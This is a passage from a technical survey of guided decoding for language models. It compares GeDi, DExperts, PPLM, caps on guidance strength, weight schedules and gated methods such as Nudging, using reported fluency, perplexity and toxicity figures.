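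In the preprint's ratings, GeDi substantially reduced toxicity without lowering linguistic quality. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 for unguided GPT-2 XL to 1.17 and 1.13 for two versions of GeDi. Linguistic quality, where higher is better, was 3.23 without guidance and 3.44 and 3.25 with it. Steering toward a topic slightly lowered quality. On the topic of business, average relevance rose from 1.95 to 4.41, while quality fell from 3.44 to 3.21.

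Krause and colleagues later asked people to rate the fluency of continuations of 50 book openings on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, and measured perplexity with GPT-2.

| Aim and selection rule | Fluency, unguided | Fluency, GeDi | Perplexity, unguided | Perplexity, GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, greedy | 4.35 | 4.43 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Positive, sampled | 4.16 | 4.35 | 13.8 | 17.3 |
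| Negative, greedy | 4.35 | 4.06 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| Negative, sampled | 4.16 | 3.88 | 13.8 | 26.7 |

Positive steering did not reduce fluency. Negative steering lowered it by almost 0.3 points with both greedy decoding and sampling, though the drop was statistically significant only with greedy decoding (p = 0.01, against 0.06 with sampling). Negative steering also raised perplexity by 37% with greedy decoding and by 93% with sampling.

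In a separate test, Krause and colleagues chose 100 prompts that tended to make GPT-2 XL produce toxic text. With greedy decoding, GeDi reduced the share of continuations that people judged toxic from 60% to 27%, and average fluency rose from 4.32 to 4.47. With sampling, toxicity fell from 49% to 16% and fluency hardly changed, from 4.10 to 4.07. Fluency may have risen with greedy decoding because raters find insults and profanity less fluent, so removing them improves the score even if the grammar is no better.

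GeDi's fluent sentences did not always form a coherent scene. In one negative sample, a woman in an office makes a sandwich and gives a huff as if someone had "taken their toothbrush and tried to use it as an axe blade". The narrator then compares what she said to a bad horror film, and a voice booms from "off-screen". Raters also scored how much each text resembled a book. GeDi's negative texts scored 4.21 with greedy decoding and 4.01 with sampling, both statistically significantly lower than the 4.45 for unguided text. This score measures coherence only indirectly, but it can help detect when a text no longer reads like the story in its prompt.

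### Which parts did the work?

Krause and colleagues tested the weighting and the filter separately, using greedy decoding for GeDi. They adjusted the settings so that all versions had similar perplexity, and used a classifier to measure how often the text had the intended sentiment or was toxic.

| Version | Wanted sentiment | Perplexity | Toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting and filter | 96% | 13.5 | 8% | 10.9 |
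| Weighting alone | 86% | 13.6 | 13% | 10.8 |
| Filter alone | 95% | 13.3 | 24% | 10.7 |

For sentiment, the filter alone worked about as well as the full method, so the weight of 30 may have contributed little there. (The comparison lists a weight of 20 for the full method, although the paper's general settings give 30.) For toxicity, the weighting mattered more. With 100 prompts, the gap between 8% and 13% could be due to chance, but the gap between 8% and 24% probably isn't.

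The weights in this test also fit the derivation. Without the filter, the weight for sentiment had to rise to 600 before perplexity reached 13.6, matching the full method's. At the hundredth token of a neutral text, 600 corresponds to an effective weight of 3, so a weight of 30 clearly does not steer the unfiltered method very hard.

The versions had similar perplexity, so the test shows how much control each part adds at a given perplexity, but not which part keeps text readable. Every version also kept the division by length, greedy selection and the repetition penalty, so we can't tell how much each of them helped.

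Greedy selection probably helped a lot. In the film example at position 20, "!!!" has a guided probability of 1.2%, so sampling would occasionally choose it by mistake, but greedy selection would not. Greedy decoding tends to loop, so GeDi's greedy runs used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. The unguided greedy runs used the same penalty, so the comparison between their ratings is fair, but it doesn't show how GeDi would perform without the penalty.

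GeDi did have a base-model candidate set when it steered GPT-3, because it faced the same 100-token limit as DExperts. Krause and colleagues tripled the weight from 30 to 90 to compensate for having fewer tokens to choose from. Human-judged toxicity fell from 57% to 21%, and fluency went from 4.32 to 4.23, which was not a statistically significant difference. The weight, candidate set and base model all changed together, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the candidates.

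### A harder test on short texts

Liu and colleagues tested GeDi against DExperts and found that GeDi's text was much less fluent. They used the scorers that GeDi's developers released, with the recommended weight of 30, but sampled continuations of at most 20 tokens from GPT-2 Large. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

| Aim | Unguided GPT-2 | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 25.5 | 60.0 | 32.4 |
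| Positive | 29.3 | 58.4 | 45.8 |
| Negative | 29.3 | 84.1 | 45.9 |

GeDi had higher perplexity than DExperts and also controlled the text less well. On neutral prompts, 86% of GeDi's continuations were positive when the goal was positive text, compared with 94% for DExperts. The highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt averaged 0.363 for GeDi and 0.314 for DExperts.

Human evaluation gave similar results. Liu and colleagues report that when the task was to turn positive prompts negative, raters thought GeDi achieved the sentiment nearly as well as DExperts, but its fluency and relevance to the prompt were much worse. One GeDi sample continues "Trust in automation can only evolve from" with "bad code to worse developers that don't know what they're doing as well".

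The short texts may explain part of the gap with GeDi's own results. The sentiment prompts had only 4 to 10 tokens, while the book openings had at least 150 characters. GeDi's effective weight is highest in the first few tokens, so a test that stops after 20 tokens covers the part of the text where guidance is strongest. A single bad token also raises perplexity more in a short text. One that adds 10 to the total negative log-probability multiplies perplexity by 1.65 over 20 tokens, but by only 1.05 over 200.

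Sampling probably contributed as well, and so did the lack of a base-model cut like the one in DExperts.

The repetition penalty may also have raised GeDi's perplexity. Liu and colleagues list a penalty of 1.2 for GeDi but none among the settings that all methods shared. Krause and colleagues had lowered it to 1.05 when they sampled. A strong penalty makes the decoder less likely to reuse common words, which can raise perplexity even without guidance. GeDi's continuations had a slightlarger share of distinct words than unguided text (0.62 against 0.58), so the problem was not simple repetition. Running unguided GPT-2 with the same penalty would show how much of the extra perplexity came from the penalty. Repeating the test with 200-token continuations would show whether GeDi's fluency recovers as its effective weight falls.

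## Should the guidance be capped, or changed along the text?

Simple arithmetic supports capping, because a cap stops one inflated rating from determining the outcome of a step. However, it also weakens correct guidance. The case for changing the weight along the text is less clear. Published comparisons give conflicting results on whether guidance should be strongest at the start, middle or end, and none appears to cover reward-guided text written from left to right.

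### A cap in the film example

A cap keeps the guidance term w·r(v) between −c and c by moving any value outside that range to the nearer end. The terms of two tokens can then differ by at most 2c, so guidance can change the odds between them by a factor of at most exp(2c). With c = 2, that factor is at most e⁴, or about 55, for any scorer and any weight.

The table applies a cap of 2 to the film example at w = 2.

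| Token | w·r | Share without a cap | Capped value | Share with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 42.2% | 2 | 82.1% |
| long | 0 | 4.3% | 0 | 8.3% |
| bad | −2 | 0.4% | −2 | 0.8% |
| fine | 1 | 3.5% | 1 | 6.8% |
| superb | 4 | 7.0% | 2 | 1.8% |
| !!! | 8 | 42.6% | 2 | 0.2% |

The cap cuts the probability of "!!!" from 43% to 0.2% and keeps "superb" possible, which the four-token candidate set excluded. But guidance now boosts "superb" no more than "good", because both reach the limit. Raising the weight further would only push more tokens to the limit and erase more of the differences between their ratings. At w = 1, the same cap gives "superb" 4.0% and "!!!" 0.4%.

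With greedy selection, a cap of c works like a loose relative threshold. A token can be selected over the base model's top token only if its base probability is at least exp(−2c) times the top token's. For c = 2, this fraction is 1.8%, which "superb" meets and "!!!" does not. A relative threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a cap of about 1.15.

When tokens are sampled, a cap limits how much guidance can favor each token, but not how many tokens it favors. In the earlier example, a tail of 50,000 tokens shares 2% of the probability. If the scorer's errors are independent and wσ = 3, a cap of 2 lowers the tail's expected share under guidance from 65% to about 5%. But if the scorer gave every tail token the maximum score the cap allows and every likely token the minimum, the tail would still take 53%.

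A candidate set removes low-probability tokens, and a cap limits the effect of guidance errors on the tokens that remain, so the two safeguards complement each other. In the four-token set at w = 2, a cap of 2 cuts the share of a mistakenly overrated "bad" from 99% to 30%.

A high score from the reward model doesn't guarantee fluent text. *TESS 2* (2025), a diffusion language model with reward guidance, gained 3 points on a test of instruction following at a guidance weight of 0.25. At much higher weights, its output was mostly dashes, which the reward model still scored highly.

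### The zero point and the lost veto

Adding the same number to every rating makes no difference unless the guidance is capped, in which case it can remove the guidance's effect entirely. If the scorer in the film example added 5 to all its ratings, every value of w·r would be at least 8 at w = 2. The cap would reduce them all to 2, and the guided distribution would equal the base model's. This matters in practice for a method like ARGS, whose average rewards reached 6 or 7. A decoder should therefore centre the ratings before capping them, for instance by subtracting the candidates' average.

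A cap also prevents the scorer from effectively ruling out a token. Suppose "bad" were a slur and the scorer gave it a score of −10. Without a cap, its probability at w = 2 would be almost zero. With a cap of 2, its probability would be 0.8%, and the chance of generating the slur at least once over 100 such steps would be 53%.

A one-sided cap solves this by limiting only how far guidance can raise a score. It replaces w·r with c when w·r exceeds c and leaves negative values unchanged. The slur disappears again, and "!!!" stays at 0.2%.

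A one-sided cap gives up the guarantee on the odds, because a token can also gain when the scorer lowers the scores of competing tokens. If the scorer wrongly rated all five English words −3 and "!!!" 0, then at w = 2 "!!!" would have a probability of 29% under a one-sided cap and 0.7% under a two-sided cap of 2.

FUDGE caps its guidance on one side, because the guidance term is the logarithm of a probability and can't exceed zero. The same is true of the general form that Shin and colleagues use, which raises the classifier's probability to a power.

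Several published methods use explicit limits in activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state instead of changing its output scores. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) measures how far the steered state lies along the steering direction and clamps that value to a fixed range. The upper limit keeps the steered feature within its natural range. The paper reports a consistent benefit from its fluency safeguards, but these include rescaling and a repetition penalty as well as the clamp.

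*Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) sets the steering strength at each step according to how much steering would change the next-token probabilities. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes the method as also capping the strength at a fixed maximum.

### Rescaling the ratings

A cap or weight that suits one reward model may be useless for another, since the spread of their ratings can differ almost a hundredfold, as Christian and colleagues found. One remedy is to standardise the ratings at each step:

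z(v) = (r(v) − m) / s

m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' ratings. The decoder uses w·z(v) instead of w·r(v). Multiplying every rating by 100 would leave z unchanged, so the weight has the same meaning for every scorer.

Standardising also acts as a cap. Among k numbers, none can lie more than √(k − 1) standard deviations from their average, so with ten candidates, z stays between −3 and 3, however extreme a rating is.

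But one extreme rating can still distort the effect of the others. In the film example with all six tokens, the 4 for "!!!" raises the average to 1.08, so "good", rated 1, falls slightly below average and loses its boost.

Rescaling at every step can also turn noise into strong guidance. If ten candidates all have ratings between 0.49 and 0.51, standardising stretches these tiny differences to the same spread as meaningful ones. It is safer to measure the spread once, over many texts, and divide by that constant.

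Published methods rescale different quantities. *A Coin Flip Per Token* restores the steered internal state to its original length. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reshapes the attribute model's token probabilities before using them as guidance. The aim is to avoid "Attribute Collapse", a rapid loss of fluency once the control strength passes a critical value.

### PPLM's two restraints

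*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a guidance method that predates FUDGE and GeDi. Before each new token, PPLM changes the base model's stored representation of the earlier text to make the wanted attribute more likely, rather than adding ratings to the model's output. It makes 3 to 10 small updates in the direction that a classifier or a list of topic words indicates, then recomputes the next-token probabilities.

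Dathathri and colleagues warn that such updates, if unchecked, quickly produce unrealistic text that satisfies the classifier. They use two restraints to prevent this.

The first is a penalty, applied in each update, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the modified and unmodified next-token probabilities. Its coefficient is 0.01, and it resembles the penalty that justifies the exponential in ordinary guided decoding.

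The second restraint averages the modified probabilities p̃ with the unmodified ones p:

q(v) ∝ p̃(v)^γ · p(v)^(1−γ)

Values of γ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. At these values, the averaging is mild. If the updates multiply the odds between two tokens by 1,000, γ = 0.9 reduces the factor to 501 and γ = 0.8 to 251. The averaging also doesn't cap this factor, so a large enough update can still make it very large. In ordinary guided decoding, averaging the guided distribution with the base model's in this way would be the same as multiplying the guidance weight by γ.

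PPLM also rescales its updates. For topic words, it divides each update by the largest update size so far, so updates are smaller at steps where a topic word is unlikely. Dividing each update by its own size would make every step equally strong, but Dathathri and colleagues wanted a topic word to appear at least once in the passage, not at every step.

With both restraints in place, the updates raised the share of texts on the wanted topic from 11% to 47%, while human fluency ratings fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. For sentiment, the success rate rose from 19% to 40%, but fluency fell much further, from 3.54 to 2.79. Perplexity didn't reflect this drop, going from 42.1 to 41.8. The experiment used both restraints whenever the updates were on, so it doesn't show how much fluency either one preserved.

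### Stopping the updates after 20 steps

PPLM can still get stuck repeating itself when its updates are too large. In one series of samples about potatoes, guided toward science, the text stayed readable up to a step size of 0.04. At 0.05 it ended by repeating the word "experiment", and at 0.1 the repetition began within the first sentence.

Dathathri and colleagues offer two remedies, reducing the step size or stopping the updates after the first 20 generation steps. They illustrate the second with pairs of samples at a step size of 0.03. In one pair, the text updated at every step reaches "A potato chip experiment, or" and then repeats "experiment" to the end. With updates for only the first 20 steps, the same opening leads to a grammatical passage about measuring how easily food "is converted into a drug". The passage makes little sense, but it stays on science and doesn't loop.

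Dathathri and colleagues print only a few samples of early stopping and report no repetition rate, perplexity or topic score for it, so we can't tell how often it works or how much control is lost. The samples also can't show that guidance works best at the start, because stopping early reduces the total amount of guidance, and a smaller step size throughout might have prevented the loop just as well.

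The result may not apply to guided decoding either. PPLM alters the stored representations of earlier tokens, and these alterations may still affect later tokens after the updates stop. When a guided decoder stops adding ratings, its earlier guidance can affect the rest of the text only through the words already chosen.

### Should guidance be strongest early or late?

The argument for strong early guidance is that an opening sets the topic and tone. After "The film was a delight", the base model will probably continue with praise on its own, and further guidance mostly adds risk. This argument favors a falling schedule, and *One Token Can Be Enough* defines two simple versions for activation steering. One steers at full strength for the first k positions and then stops, while the other reduces the strength linearly to zero. GeDi's division by length has a similar effect.

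Falling schedules have some support in activation steering. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* found that, of the approaches it first tested, diminishing steering was the best at keeping text fluent while still achieving the aim. But the best starting strength depended on the property. A strength of 1 was enough for some properties, while others needed much more.

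The argument for strong late guidance is that scores for short openings are unreliable, because one or two words give a reward model little information. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) repeats Rashid and colleagues' warning that ratings of partial texts can be arbitrary. A mistake near the end also affects less of the text.

But the theorem of Rashid and colleagues applies to every unfinished text, even one missing only its last word, so it doesn't show that ratings improve steadily as the text grows. Late guidance also can't repair an opening that went in the wrong direction.

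Other methods deal with short openings differently. FUDGE trains its classifier on them. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* lets the model write a longer stretch before each rating. If the stretch is long enough to hold the whole answer, the method generates several complete answers and keeps the best one.

Varying the guidance weight along the text can produce more bad tokens than a constant weight with the same average, because the risk of a bad token can grow much faster than the weight. In the film example, using w = 2 for half the steps and no guidance for the other half gives an average weight of 1. But the average risk of "!!!" is 21%, about seven times the 3% risk at a constant weight of 1. This average is the same whichever half comes first. A schedule therefore has to apply strong guidance where ratings are more reliable or more useful, or combine it with a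 cap.

### Eight schedules in a diffusion model

*Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of schedules. It uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which fills in each answer over 60 denoising steps. The model predicts each token with and without the instruction, and the guidance weight exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, so the guidance uses no separate scorer.

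One study compared a constant weight and six hand-designed curves with a schedule learned by reinforcement learning. During training, a small network chose among 13 weights from 0 to 3 as the text was generated. The researchers then averaged its choices into one fixed curve per task.

The four tasks were writing a sentence containing ten keywords, shortening a sentence to between 40% and 80% of its length, rewriting a positive review as negative, and rewriting a negative review as positive. Each cell in the table gives the success rate followed by the perplexity.

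| Schedule | Keywords | Length | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 71.4%, 61 | 76.0%, 302 | 99.0%, 185 | 32.8%, 137 |
| Linear rise | 73.8%, 62 | 85.4%, 375 | 98.6%, 346 | 38.0%, 301 |
| Cosine rise | 70.6%, 67 | 87.2%, 379 | 98.2%, 339 | 38.2%, 326 |
| Linear fall | 66.2%, 89 | 65.6%, 397 | 98.4%, 165 | 27.0%, 99 |
| Cosine fall | 68.0%, 88 | 63.2%, 399 | 98.6%, 151 | 26.0%, 95 |
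| Peak in the middle | 73.8%, 65 | 78.0%, 295 | 97.6%, 199 | 38.6%, 163 |
| Dip in the middle | 68.8%, 76 | 75.0%, 543 | 97.8%, 241 | 29.8%, 141 |
| Learned (average curve) | 74.6%, 56 | 92.8%, 206 | 99.4%, 145 | 40.2%, 110 |

Zhou and Van de Cruys conclude that rising schedules improve control and harm fluency, while falling schedules do the opposite. Their figures support this only in part. Falling schedules lowered perplexity for sentiment, but for keywords and length they gave worse control and higher perplexity than a constant weight.

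The learned schedule had the highest success rate on all four tasks and the lowest perplexity on three. Its advantage on the length task is far too large to be due to chance. The 3-point gain on the keyword task is less certain, because each task had only 500 test examples.

The learned curves differed between tasks. For keywords and length, guidance rose until around the middle of the process and then fell. For sentiment, it started high and declined. But the hand-designed falling curves had the lowest success rates at turning negative reviews positive, 26% and 27%, compared with 40% for the learned curve. The starting level and speed of the decline evidently matter as much as the general shape.

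The comparison also gives the learned schedule an advantage. The constant weight was the best fixed value for each task, but the learned curve had 30 adjustable points and about 3,000 training examples per task. Its training reward combined control and perplexity, the same measures used in the table. The test used new prompts, so the network didn't just memorise answers, but it may have learned to score well on these particular measures.

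These schedules also change the weight by denoising step, not by position in the text. At each step, LLaDA reveals the tokens it predicts with the most confidence, so it may fill in the last word of a phrase before the first. It works through the text in blocks from left to right, so later steps loosely correspond to later positions, but a high weight for the first 20 steps is not the same as a high weight for the first 20 words.

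### An audio model that follows position

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction*, did schedule guidance by position. Their model turns a text description into sound and generates a ten-second clip as 256 tokens in order. It uses the same kind of guidance as LLaDA, exaggerating the difference that the description makes. For token i of n, the weight is

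w(i) = 1 + (w₀ − 1)·(1 − (i − 1)/(n − 1))

With the default w₀ = 7, the weight falls linearly from 7 at the first token to 1 at the last, so the guidance never switches off. Yang and colleagues explain that the first tokens follow the description closely and later ones have more freedom.

They say this schedule worked better than a constant weight and the linear schedule of an earlier image model, but they give no figures for either comparison. They report results for different starting weights, with the best at around 7, but those runs all used the falling schedule, so they can't show that a falling weight is better than a constant one. Sound may also differ from text here, since a slightly wrong sound doesn't break a grammatical rule.

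### Left-to-right text

No published test appears to compare rising with falling weights for reward-guided text written from left to right. Methods usually keep the weight constant. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* defines its scores with a single fixed weight, and *SyRuP* uses one fixed weight for each of its two signals.

The closest tests use classifiers and adjust the guidance weight according to the base model's predictions rather than the position in the text. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, argue that text degenerates when guidance forces an attribute into a place where it doesn't fit the base model's predictions. In their example, PPLM is steering toward military topics and has generated that the potato "was also one of the world's first". GPT-2 predicts words such as "crops" or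 "vegetables" next, but PPLM produces "war weapons", and soon after "it was war war for war".

CAT-PAW adds up the base model's probabilities for a list of attribute words, divides the sum by a threshold, and multiplies the guidance weight by the result. Guidance is therefore stronger where those words are already more likely. With this weighting, the model writes "major crops" after "first" and brings in the navy later, after "British". For detoxification, the same rule strengthens guidance when the base model is about to write something toxic.

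Gu and colleagues tested this on four methods, asking for positive continuations of "My dog died" and "The food is awful" at different guidance weights. The table shows averages over all weights, with positivity measured by a classifier.

| Method | Positivity, original | Positivity, CAT-PAW | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, CAT-PAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 47.6% | 47.2% | 40.7 | 28.3 |
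| FUDGE | 43.6% | 46.6% | 64.3 | 62.9 |
| GeDi | 50.3% | 52.1% | 51.1 | 49.5 |
| DExperts | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.8 | 56.1 |

Perplexity fell a lot for PPLM but only slightly for the other three, which gained 2 to 3 points of positivity instead. Human fluency ratings at each method's best weight likewise rose from 2.73 to 3.03 for PPLM and by at most 0.05 for the others. Two opening phrases are also limited evidence for a general conclusion.

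Shin and colleagues vary the weight with entropy. Their method, ECO, gives the base model and the classifier each a multiplier of

α = 1 + 1/(1 + entropy)

and then multiplies each one's log-probabilities by its own α. The decoder selects greedily, so only the ratio of the two multipliers matters. Both lie between 1 and 2, which means that the effective guidance weight can't fall below half its normal value or rise above double. Unlike methods that skip steps, ECO therefore always applies some guidance.

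In a well-designed test, Shin and colleagues adjusted each method's basic weight until the grammar score matched that of the unguided model, then compared how often the replies had the wanted emotion. With FUDGE, ECO raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.0%. With another guided method, Director, the gain was 2.9 points on a base model of 176 million parameters, but only 0.4 points at 1.1 billion and 0.2 at 7 billion. On a second dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.7 points.

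Varying the weight may not have caused these gains. Before computing entropy, the published formula exponentiates and rescales the candidates' probabilities, which makes them nearly equal. With 50 candidates and a temperature of 1, the base model's α would be 1.2044 when one token has all the probability and 1.2036 when all 50 are equally likely. The classifier's α would be almost constant too, so the method would behave like a fixed weight. Either the software computes entropy differently, or the gains have another cause. Comparing ECO with a fixed weight equal to ECO's average weight would help settle this.

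## Can guidance be left out at most steps?

On the tasks tested so far, a decoder can often skip guidance at about nine steps in ten and keep most of the benefit. It skips the steps where the base model is confident of its next token. However, most of the evidence concerns accuracy, safety and reward, and very little concerns fluency. The method also has two weaknesses. The guide may be no better than the base model at the guided steps, and the base model may be confident of a wrong token.

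### One step of a gated decoder

A gated decoder first runs the base model and checks the probability of its top token. If that probability reaches a threshold, the decoder writes the token without calling the guide. Otherwise the gate opens and the decoder calls the guide, which may be a scorer or a second language model. In the film example, the top token "good" has a probability of 0.4, so the gate would open at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3.

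Some gates instead open when entropy is high, which can give a different result from a test of the top token's probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, the entropy is 0.95 nats. If one token has 45% and 550 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 4.2 nats. A gate based on the top probability treats both steps the same.

The basic argument for gating is that divergences from the base model add up over a text. If each guided step may move the distribution by 0.5 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms), guiding all 200 tokens of an answer allows 100 nats of drift, while guiding a tenth of them allows 10.

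The actual saving depends on how strong the guidance is, because confident and uncertain steps don't drift by the same amount. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the guidance term w·r is higher for the second. The table shows how far guidance moves the distribution, in nats.

| Base probabilities | Second token favoured by 2 | Second token favoured by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 3.20 |
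| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

If an answer has 180 steps of the first kind and 20 of the second, skipping guidance at the confident steps reduces the total drift from 20 nats to 7 under the gentler guidance and from 590 to 14 under the stronger. Gating therefore reduces drift most when guidance is strong enough to overturn a confident prediction.

A relative threshold also acts as a gate, because guidance can't change the choice when only one candidate is left. A gate set at 0.4 skips guidance at many more steps than a relative threshold of 0.1 does, but when it allows guidance, it doesn't limit which tokens the guide can promote. A decoder can use both the gate and the threshold.

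### Where base and aligned models disagree

The case for gating on confidence is based on comparisons between base models and their aligned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had aligned models answer questions and checked how the base versions ranked each token. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's first choice was outside the base model's top three.

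The two models disagreed most often where the base model was unsure. When its top probability was below 0.1, they preferred different tokens more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would have applied guidance at 11% of positions, including over 80% of the alignment-related ones.

The pattern is similar in mathematics. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) studied four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions preferred a different token from the base model at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

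They then let each base model write and used the trained version's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2. This rule applied to 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained version's accuracy for one pair, came close for another and improved substantially on the base model for the other two. As a control, they inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20 at the positions where the two versions disagreed. This gave no improvement, so a gate that finds the right positions still needs a guide to supply the right tokens.

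### Nudging with single words

Fei and colleagues' method, Nudging, uses a small aligned model to guide a large base model. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. Working in whole words allows the two models to have different vocabularies. Each time the small model takes over, it also writes a short continuation. If this reaches the end of the answer, the decoder keeps all of it and stops.

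The small model can do this job because its predictions often match those of larger aligned models at these positions. For Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the large aligned model's most likely token was among the small model's top three at 58% to 88% of alignment-related positions. For OLMo, the range was only 38% to 47%.

In most tests, the small model supplied about 10% of the final tokens. The table shows average scores on 11 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

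| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging did about as well as aligning the large model itself. The thresholds, 0.4 for Llama and 0.3 for the other two, were chosen to give the best results, but performance was fairly stable between 0.2 and 0.5.

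Most of the inserted words were formatting or transitions. In one sample, Llama 2 without nudging gives a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem about apple slices, then repeats the question. With nudging, the answer begins "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reaches the right total. The base models' low scores may therefore reflect poor instruction-following as much as poor reasoning.

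Fei and colleagues also compared Nudging with proxy tuning, which guides every step using the difference between two small models, much as DExperts does. On a smaller set of questions, Nudging scored 5 to 10 points higher for all three model families. But the two methods also differ in how they use their guides, so the gate may not explain the higher scores.

Text can drift far from the base model even when few steps are guided. Replacing a word outright ignores the base model's probabilities, and choosing a token with a base probability of 0.01 adds log(100), or 4.6 nats, of drift. Twenty such replacements in a 200-token answer would add 92 nats, almost as much as guiding every token by 0.5 nats. Handing sentences back and forth can also leave noticeable breaks in the text. One nudged answer about passwords ends with "Those this helps!", apparently a garbled "Hope this helps!"

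GPT-4o rated Nudging's answers to open-ended instructions about as highly as those of aligned models, so such errors were probably not common. But the tests didn't measure grammar or repetition separately.

### Gating a scorer

Unlike Nudging, which replaces words, most guided decoding adjusts probabilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested gates with this ordinary guided rule in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. At each step where the gate was open, a scorer rated the base model's top-k tokens. At every other step, the base model's probabilities did not change.

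The experiments compared several gates for choosing which steps to guide. One gate chose steps at random, and another guided only the first part of the answer, which amounts to stopping guidance after a fixed number of steps. Others used the base model's entropy or how far back in the text its attention reached. When the gates guided the same share of tokens, the entropy gate was consistently the best. Since the random gate guided just as many tokens, the gain came from choosing better steps and not merely from guiding fewer.

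The best balance between reward and computation usually came from guiding 20% to 80% of tokens, considerably more than Nudging's 10%. For strong base models such as Qwen3, guiding 20% was sometimes enough to match or beat the instruction-trained version.

Guiding every token can be harmful, but the effect also depends on the scorer. With a small Qwen model, ARGS at every step lowered the average reward on general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57, as judged by a separate reward model. A scorer trained to rate partial answers, also used at every step, raised it to 5.53. Gating may therefore help most when the scorer is poor, because the scorer is then used at fewer steps.

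### When the guide is no better

A gate turns on guidance at steps where the base model does poorly, and the guide may do poorly there too. *To Intervene or Not* tested Nudging with nine newer models on six benchmarks, and the results varied widely. When a small Qwen model guided a larger one, performance fell on every benchmark.

The effect also depended on the task. Llama 3.1 8B answered 11% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly on its own, 59% with Gemma 3 1B as its guide and 27% with Qwen3 1.7B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, its score fell from 58% alone to 45% with Gemma and 48% with Qwen. The small guides may have made its answers better organised but replaced some of its knowledge with their own mistakes.

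Bad guidance can also lead to more guidance. In one example, the guide writes a plus sign where the problem requires subtraction. The base model becomes less certain after the error, so the decoder calls the guide at 28% of tokens, compared with 12% when a better guide helps with the same problem. Across model pairs, more frequent guidance correlated with worse results, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Performance tended to be poor when guidance supplied more than 20% of the tokens.

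A cap that rejected all guidance once its share passed 15% lowered mathematics scores by 2 to 9 percentage points for all four pairs tested. Such a cap discards good suggestions along with bad ones, so the frequency of guidance is more useful as a warning sign than as something to control directly.

The paper's proposed remedy, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities whenever the gate opens:

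P(v) = α·P_guide(v) + (1 − α)·P_base(v)

The weight α is the guide's top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities. BlendIn adds a bonus of at most 0.1 if the base model also gives a high probability to the guide's first choice. The decoder then picks the token with the highest blended probability.

Suppose the base model gives its top token 0.35 and the guide gives a different token 0.20. Without the bonus, α is 0.20 / 0.55, or 0.36. If each model gives the other's top token 0.05, the base model's token gets 0.24 after blending and the guide's gets 0.10, so the guide's low-confidence choice is filtered out. But if the guide gave its token 0.90, α would rise to 0.72 and the guide's token would win easily, even if it was a mistake.

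The paper reports improvements of up to 50%, but that figure comes from a safety test where the score rose from 10% to 15% on 100 prompts. On the full test sets, six of nine results were unchanged and the largest gain was 2 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. There is little evidence so far that blending works better than plain replacement.

Another approach is to check the guide's confidence before using it. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied a system for writing secure code in which a small security model proposes tokens to a larger base model. The original rule accepts a token if the base model's probability for it is more than 0.3 times the security model's. If both models give a token a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 1 and the token passes. If the security model gives it 0.9 and the base model 0.2, the ratio is 0.22 and the token fails. The rule therefore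 favours tokens that the security model proposes with low confidence, and it does most harm when both models have low confidence.

CoGate uses the security model only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. With one 7-billion-parameter base model, this raised the score from 32.8% to 35.2% on a test that required code to be both working and secure. The gain is modest, but requiring code to work is a stricter check on coherence than most tests of prose.

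### Rating segments instead of tokens

A gate can also decide when to rate the text, rather than which token to change. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CARDS. The base model writes without guidance until its entropy reaches a threshold, which usually marks the start of a new unit of meaning. A reward model then rates the text so far, including the new segment. If the rating is too low, the decoder will probably reject the segment and sample another. The required rating rises as the answer grows.

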